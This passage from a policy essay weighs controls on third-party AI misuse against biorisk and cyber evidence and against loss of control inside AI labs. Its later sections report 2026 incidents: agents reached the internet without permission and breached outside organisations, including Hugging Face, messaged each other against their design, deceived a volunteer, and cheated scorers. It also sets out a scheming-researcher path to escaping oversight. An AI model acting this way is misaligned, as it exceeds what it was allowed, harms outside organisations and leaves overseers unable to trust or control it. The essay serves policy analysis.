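The trial also provides little evidence about more skilled attackers. The models in it often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and supplies, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists can get more from a model because they notice when it is wrong. Developers have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

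Developers' own tests have been more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. According to the same paper, earlier uplift studies were often very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

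Both findings can be right, because most earlier studies tested written planning, while Active Site tested hands-on laboratory work. AI models already beat experts on written biology tests, including on how to fix a failing experiment. But both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

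If an unfiltered model barely helps a novice, filtering it prevents very little. The trial therefore weakens the case for output safeguards on 2025 models about as much as it weakens the reasons to fear those models. The case for safeguards today rests on newer models and more skilled users, and nobody has yet published a trial of this size on either.

### What experts expect from AI and from safeguards

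Researchers have asked people to estimate the chance of an epidemic because no laboratory trial can measure it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with a strong record of predicting world events in 2025. They were asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

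The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate was 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Even with those capabilities, it was only 0.4% if companies put safeguards on their models and suppliers had to screen DNA orders. If these rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline, 14% with the more capable AI, and 4% with the more capable AI plus safeguards and screening.

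On these figures, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This is the strongest number I know of in favour of a third-party regime, because neither measure requires a frontier program to slow down.

The 0.4% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Experts and generalists also forecast the Active Site trial, and they expected 12% of people to finish the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, and the gap between them was much too large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalists came closer than the biologists, and that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk after seeing the results. The 0.4% also depends on safeguards being in place and hard to avoid, which arbitrage and open models put in doubt.

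*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a simple model of attacks by one person from past cases and expert opinion. If AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 more deaths in an average year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. But the ten-point rise is an assumption. Hong and colleagues saw no rise in completion of their central tasks, although their sample was too small to rule one out.

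Both estimates concern epidemics far smaller than the devastation Bostrom has in mind. A safeguard that stops nine-tenths of amateurs might stop a smaller share of the few people skilled enough to cause devastation on that scale.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI has already changed what hackers do. On November 3, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploiting more flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used programs that security testers had built to let AI agents probe a network.

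Japan has the most detailed figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about ten in September to 52 in October. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, says that the breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population. It only supposes that AI tools were behind many of the attacks.

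The number of successful attackers may have grown much less than the number of reports, because one attack can lead to many reports. The commission warns that a company and its contractor may both report the same event, and a single break-in at a shared service can affect thousands of firms. On November 13, an attack on one such service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

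The FBI said in a December notice that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Targeting an organisation in a critical sector is also much less serious than shutting off its power or water.

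This rise in crime and espionage is serious, but it isn't evidence of a coming catastrophe. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Most hackers want money or information, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Better tools help them steal more, but don't give them any more reason to kill large numbers of people.

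The attacks are evidence of how well controls on access are working. Criminals took up AI within months, through open models and resold accounts that customer checks didn't stop. The FBI has also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the most popular attack programs. An agreement about non-state actors would not cover the state-sponsored groups.

Worse attacks may be coming. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns in its headline of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. On December 1, the agency reported another jump in AI capability after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. But the NCSC said the tools behind the autumn attacks gave a typical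 attacker no new capability. The best models can therefore do more than the tools criminals have been using, and staged access is most useful while that gap lasts.

### Whether materials and skill matter more than information

Sceptics object that attackers usually fail because they can't get the materials or do the work, and rarely because they lack information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued more broadly that both the theories of how AI adds to biological risk and the tests of those theories were too uncertain to settle what safeguards should look like.

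The Active Site trial largely supports the sceptics. Its participants had the internet, a fully equipped laboratory and pay for their time, but only nine of 153 completed the central tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory. Even a large gain in skill might not raise the danger proportionally. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak only to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

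But if materials are the main obstacle, controls should guard the materials, as DNA screening does. Qi similarly says that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily. The objection is therefore a reason to shift effort from guardrails to screening, at least for biology.

Skill may not remain an obstacle, either. People with AI got further through the steps even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues expect better interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work to change how much AI helps. The objection is weak for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs only a computer and a connection, and AI provides most of the skill.

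### Whether rules between states can bind people who ignore them

A protocol between Washington and Beijing works through governments, which can regulate the companies that run the models and sell the DNA, so it can work even though terrorists won't obey it.

Zheng cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly about states, but over several decades it also kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' reach, without needing any terrorist group's agreement. Governments controlled the critical materials and technology, took on duties to regulate companies and individuals on their own territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

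He doesn't think this system would transfer easily to AI. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to produce, while AI models are cheap to use, easy to copy and already part of ordinary business. A rule between states can stop an attacker only if the attacker must go through somebody who obeys it, such as an AI company or a DNA supplier. People who have downloaded a capable model no longer need the AI company, so the rule can stop them only if they need a supplier, which hackers don't.

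Like Bostrom, Zheng thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be only a start. He calls their cooperation necessary but "far from sufficient," and wants the two governments to take the matter to the United Nations. Qi warns that strict controls could also hold back poorer countries that need AI for their own development. That would be unfair, and it could also cause the controls to fail, since governments that the regime shuts out have little reason to enforce it.

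## How capabilities spread from exempt programs to everyone else

Guardrails and customer checks stop only people who have to access the model through the company that runs it. A capability developed in an exempt program can reach everyone else by four routes. A developer can publish a model's weights. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Someone can steal the weights or use the model without permission. Other researchers can discover the same methods independently, which becomes cheaper every year.

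### Open-weight release

Exempt programs publish many of the best open-weight models. In early December 2026, the strongest one came from Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer. American frontier companies tend to publish weaker models and keep their best ones private. For example, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it did not release. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

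A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Publication ends all of that permanently, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stressed in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study its internal workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would do more to block this route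 than any check on customers. The rule would also have to cover the exempt programs, because they make so many of these models.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar answers. The second model gains much of the first model's ability, even if the developer has no access to the first model's weights. Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

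In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but grants that the technique is legitimate and useful in research. The agencies object to the scale, the restricted abilities the companies sought, and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

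Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their services better, but if it is only one of several, Chinese models would keep improving at a good pace anyway.

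A regime aimed at terrorists and criminals doesn't prohibit any of this, since several of the accused companies are themselves exempt. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train its R1 and V3 models, and DeepSeek published the weights of both. If they are right, capabilities spread from private American models to a Chinese developer and then to anyone with an internet connection, without any terrorist or criminal having to break a rule.

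Distillation requires the stronger model's answers, so a company can hinder it by serving only a few trusted customers. But the company then loses most of its revenue, and the agencies describe a grey market of resellers who hide the identity of the model's users.

### Theft and unauthorised access

Anthropic took a cautious approach in April 2026 by withholding Mythos from the public. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had begun using the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said that the group had used Mythos regularly since that day, though not for hacking, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

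Anthropic replied that it was investigating. It had found no sign that the activity went beyond an outside vendor's environment or affected its own systems.

For that group, there was no delay between the restricted model and outside use. Stolen weights would still have caused far more damage, because a company can't recall a stolen file the way it can cut off an account. The case also points to a difficulty with giving defenders early access. About 50 organisations could use Mythos in April, and 150 by July. Each new organisation can repair its own systems sooner, but it also brings in more employees and contractors who might misuse the access or lose control of it.

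### Independent rediscovery

Outsiders can also reach a capability without help from the exempt program, and some of the research this requires takes little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

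Small experiments alone don't get a group to the frontier, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and testing them at full size takes far more chips. The people who can do this work are also scarce, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Rediscovery is therefore a slow way to match the newest model, but it is much easier to match one from a few years ago, which may be all an attacker needs.

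### How long the delay is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a private model on public sale first reached an open model's score. This delay was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. It had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. The delay for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

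Averages over longer periods are similar. Epoch AI estimated the delay at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated it at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can finish.

The delay seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched private models from six or seven months earlier.

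Washington restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users, but about five months after it appeared, anyone in any country could download a model that performed about as well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the comparison in December, and noted that neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

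These figures could be too short. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Distilled models also do better on standard tests than in messier work, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). And an average hides sudden jumps at the frontier. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the newest Moonshot model was significantly weaker at hacking than the latest private ones. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

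On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might get better results from them. AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking. The five-month delay in hacking is weak evidence about the delay in dangerous biology.

### What falling costs add

Once outsiders can get a capability, the price of using it falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

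AISI found even larger cost differences between particular models. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later with open weights, cost $0.28. At those prices, $125 would buy a criminal ten attempts with Opus 4.5 or more than 400 with V4-Pro.

Cheap models also need less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier (study listed in its *Open-weight models* collection). Someone who runs a model at home doesn't rent chips from a cloud company that might notice how they use it. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may slow, because very small models probably can't do long and varied work however well developers train them.

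### A worked example

Suppose an exempt program releases a model with a dangerous new capability at the start of December 2026. Controls on access to that model protect people at most until open-weight models have the same capability. If that takes four months, the protection ends by the start of April 2027, and if it takes seven, by the start of July.

For example, two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with strong security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which is roughly how an attacker would run an open model. If the usual delay before open models catch up holds, one could solve the test between April and July, or a little sooner if the delay is measured from the models' release.

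By then, organisations with similar networks need to have found their weaknesses, written fixes and installed them. Fixes that are written but not installed leave the organisations exposed. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixed version reached users. Hospitals and power companies may need months to approve a software change, so they would have to start in December.

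If the program had kept the model secret since September, outsiders might still not catch up until the spring or summer. Defenders would have had three months less to prepare, unless the program warned them privately.

### Toner's argument against nonproliferation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, shares the fear behind a third-party regime. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that advanced AI could help terrorists kill on a huge scale, that some would try, and that present defences could not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to keep such models away from outsiders indefinitely.

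She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The most capable system of the day costs more to train each year, so only a few organisations can build one and a government can watch them all. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce each year after someone first reaches it, so a government has to watch more and more people. Terrorists need a model good enough for one attack, and they can wait for it to become cheap.

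This further weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though uranium is scarce. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. Inspectors would have to treat every landowner as a suspect and would still miss some. She expects a permanent ban on dangerous AI to become just as intrusive and work just as badly.

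Her alternative relies on the delay between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer." During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and help power and water companies improve their security. Governments can lengthen the buffer by briefly delaying open releases, or make it more useful by forecasting which capabilities are coming.

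So Toner would keep many of the tools of a third-party regime, but use them to gain time. She acknowledges that this might fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, during economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

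The 2026 figures make her plan look more urgent and more difficult. For biology, the forecasts matter most, because a vaccine factory takes more than five months to build and the work has to begin well before the dangerous model exists.

### The case for resilience

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observed that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, of which aligned models are only one. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb an attack and recover, the most neglected. Resilience also works against attackers whom no agreement covers, including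 a sponsor's own spies.

Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on the technology. If so, defenders will probably adapt slowly too, since they are also organisations. A critic quoted in The Next Web says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Slow adoption may delay AI's benefits across the economy but do little to delay a small group of criminals. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by saying that institutions need serious reform, but reform also takes time.

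The best reason to value even a short delay is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose hospitals hear about a new threat after one month and need nine more to prepare, so they are ready in month ten. If attackers get the capability in month four, the hospitals are exposed for six months. If controls on third parties delay the attackers by three months, the hospitals are exposed for only three. With a 1% chance of a disastrous attack in each exposed month, the delay cuts the total risk from about 6% to about 3%.

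The same three-month delay reduces risk much less if defenders prepare slowly. If they need three years, the delay shortens their exposure from 33 months to 30 and lowers the risk from about 28% to 26%. If they never prepare, it only postpones the danger.

### Whether the exemption defeats the regime's own aim

A third-party regime keeps outsiders some distance behind the frontier, but the exempt programs decide how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the exempt programs are two years away from a dangerous capability and outsiders trail them by six months. Outsiders get it in 30 months. If the exempt programs double their speed, they reach it in one year and outsiders get it in 18 months. Defenders then have one year less to prepare, even though nobody has broken the agreement.

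Faster progress also gives defenders better tools. Toner accepts that a stronger model can sometimes protect against a weaker one, though this will probably help more against hackers than against a pandemic.

The damage the exemption does also depends on what it covers. If it allows a leading developer to publish a model that can help with mass murder, it defeats the regime's aim, because terrorists can download what the regime was supposed to keep from them. The sponsors could correct this without slowing their own programs by agreeing to withhold the weights of any model above a set level of danger, and to treat distillation and theft between their companies as a shared security problem. Outsiders would then have to rely on slower ways of getting the same capabilities. But the agreement would limit the sponsors' own companies, and Chinese developers in particular would have to stop publishing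 their best models. Even then, the exempt programs would keep creating capabilities that outsiders eventually reproduce, and defenders would have to be ready for each one.

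## Whether controls on third parties reach loss of control inside the exempt programs

A delay of a few months helps defenders when the attacker is an outsider waiting for open models to catch up. It doesn't help against a misaligned system, which can do harm from the computers on which its developer trained it, before any outsider has used it. The argument that a third-party regime misses this danger has three premises and a conclusion:

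1. Loss of control can begin wherever people train and use the most capable AI systems.
2. The exempt programs have those systems first, often in internal deployment.
3. A third-party regime acts on who gets access afterwards.
4. So a third-party regime does not act on this danger at its source.

A regime that leaves the exempt programs alone could still lower the risk of loss of control a little, for example by keeping stolen copies of their models away from careless people.

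### Where loss of control can begin

Which system is most capable changes over time, but the risk of losing control depends on whether a system can outmaneuver the people monitoring it. An open-weight model might reach that level some months after a private one, and the people who download it might monitor it less carefully than Google or OpenAI would.

Loss of control could therefore also begin outside the exempt programs, and a third-party regime that stopped the release of dangerous weights would help prevent it. But this benefit would come late, because an exempt program would already have run such a system for months, probably in far more copies.

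The most direct evidence that loss of control could begin inside a developer comes from METR. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and shared private information about how staff monitored them. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures.

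The companies had some influence over what the public learned. Any company could have quietly dropped out before approving the release of its information, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. These conditions are more likely to have made the published findings too mild than too alarming.

### What internal deployment involves

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. Because AI researchers are scarce, a system that can do their work may be worth more to its developer than to any customer, and keeping it private also prevents rivals from learning about it.

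Internal users also get a different system than customers do. Companies usually train public models to refuse harmful requests, add filters, and log and limit access. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The same model therefore has more opportunity to cause harm inside the company than in public, with fewer safeguards to prevent it.

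Outsiders can see very little of an AI system used only inside a company, because it draws none of the complaints, independent tests or attention from competitors that a public product attracts. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that in April 2025 they had no public evidence on whether companies applied weaker safeguards to their most advanced internal systems.

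Developers make money by selling access, so they may have a model to themselves for only weeks before customers get it. The danger inside the program continues after release, because the developer's own copies keep their special permissions.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

Stix and colleagues worry most about companies using AI internally for AI research. They report that in 2024 Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited Dario Amodei's estimate that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's. The two companies may count differently, and writing code is only part of research. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

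The path to loss of control starts when a developer gives research work to a system that is "scheming," or covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The system performs well, so staff see no reason to remove it. The work gives it computing power and access to code. If it also does safety research, it may help design the tests meant to catch systems like itself. It could then influence how the next model is trained, and people would understand less of the process with each generation. Kwon and Casper make the related point that no single inspection captures the whole risk once a system can start training runs and change the code that other systems depend on.

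Controls on third parties have nothing to act on in that sequence, because no customer logs in, nobody publishes the weights and no terrorist is involved. The weak point of the sequence is its assumption of a hidden aim that lasts from one task to the next. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about much of the rest of the sequence, but not about this assumption.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

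Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity began on July 8 and the break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own test, and on July 20, twelve days after the activity began, it realised that its models were probably responsible. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

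The models obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They also gained administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Signs had appeared earlier. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and around May 26 an internal team saw some of these messages, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI intervened after another alert on July 5, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7, one day before the activity that led to Hugging Face. Some employees had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant.

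Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of it came from another model, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an even more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

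This strongly supports the second premise. A third-party regime would not have applied, because OpenAI's staff were running OpenAI's models on OpenAI's computers, and rules about customers or publication would not have covered the prototype. One of the regime's tools, a standing arrangement to share information about attackers, might still have brought the two companies together sooner, since they made the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials.

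### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

Anthropic started looking on July 23 and had identified all three cases by the next day, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, models got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data, and that in another, malicious software written by a model ran on 15 outside computers.

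Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. That low rate is reassuring, but it also makes such cases hard to find. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of picking any of the six.

A third-party regime might have vetted Irregular, the outside contractor that provided the test environment. But vetting is meant to identify people with bad intentions, and the cause here was a misunderstanding between two honest companies about whether the test machines were connected to the internet.

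### Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

In late July, AI agents that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the 19 actions came from 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another independent tester disclosed further cases on the day AISI published its findings.

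This is the only incident that an American and Chinese regime could plausibly have prevented, because AISI is a British body outside the exempt programs. A strict regime could have refused AISI access to models without their usual filters. The 19 actions would then not have happened, but AISI would not have discovered the behaviour either, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have gone on using the same models.

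### The tens of thousands of episodes under review

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

The companies found many of these episodes in reviews of their own models, and most are not known to have caused harm. Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no detection times for the group as a whole. The count includes both successful and failed attempts, and some came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. The episodes vary in severity and are comparable to those OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days. In one of those, OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

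The total is less surprising given that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of adversarial tests, where a task could not be solved any other way, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. We can therefore learn little from the total about how dangerous a typical run is, but more about the burden on human overseers, who can't closely read tens of thousands of long records.

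A third-party regime would not have covered the episodes in the companies' own testing. Some of the other episodes happened in the real world, where checks on customers would stop a criminal but not an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer.

### How far faulty tests explain the incidents

Several commentators have read these events as accidents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked outsiders while testing models with their safety filters off. The security specialist Bruce Schneier read AISI's exact instructions to the agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

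Much of the evidence supports them. All three organisations removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. OpenAI calls its case an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

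Normal safeguards would also have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the set-up ChatGPT customers get could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in all three of its cases.

These facts are reassuring about public products but much less so about internal ones, because Kwon and Casper count weaker safeguards among the features that distinguish internal deployment. A developer could keep its public safeguards on for internal use, which would probably help a great deal, but a third-party regime does not require it to.

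False beliefs about the tests don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, either. In four runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system and carried on. AISI saw unauthorised actions even in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assignment.

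Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and reports that it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI, however, calls its models' behaviour misaligned. Its investigation found that a model had once earned a reward in training by copying a hidden answer, and that cheating had become more common over the training runs before the incident. Models ordinarily become misaligned in this way. The faulty tests gave the models an opportunity to cheat on a large scale, but the tendency seems to have come at least partly from training.

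### What separates these events from a catastrophe

In every case, people could stop the models once they knew what was happening. AISI took an hour to do so. OpenAI took longer. It reported that the related models were shut down by July 23, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

The agents' aims were also narrow. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they disguised cheating, they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which went beyond their immediate interest. But no investigator has described an aim that would have outlasted the tests, such as staying in operation or gaining power over people.

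To cause a catastrophe, a system would need a more lasting aim, the ability to keep running while its developer tried to stop it, and access to something far more dangerous than code and customer records. July's events fell far short of that. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's assessment, attributes much of the gap to the agents' lack of strategic judgment and reliability. These are limits of ability, and developers are working hard to remove them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

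Researchers who call the incidents warnings focus mainly on how the harm was avoided. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier." A tired or trusting volunteer might have accepted the malicious code.

Detection time is another reason for concern. Detection took twelve days at OpenAI, about three months for the oldest case at Anthropic and three days at AISI. All three organisations kept detailed records of what the agents did, and the agents were mostly not trying to hide from people. A system that was trying to hide would presumably take longer to catch.

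On a more hopeful reading of the same facts, developers found these failures while the harm was small and now know much more about containing their tests. Mills reports that some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe, and that security researchers see simple fixes for parts of it. Other executives and safety researchers told her they had limited confidence in preventing all such behaviour, because a capable model may find a way around the rules that nobody had thought to forbid.

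### Doubts about the threat itself

Some sceptics doubt that loss of control is a realistic danger. Chinese officials reportedly dismissed American concerns about it as theoretical at the Geneva talks in May 2024. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from an unsigned web article, *US and China Resume AI Talks Amid Breakthrough Fears* (2026). If the report is accurate, the officials' position was more reasonable then than it would be now, since the talks took place two years before models broke into Hugging Face.

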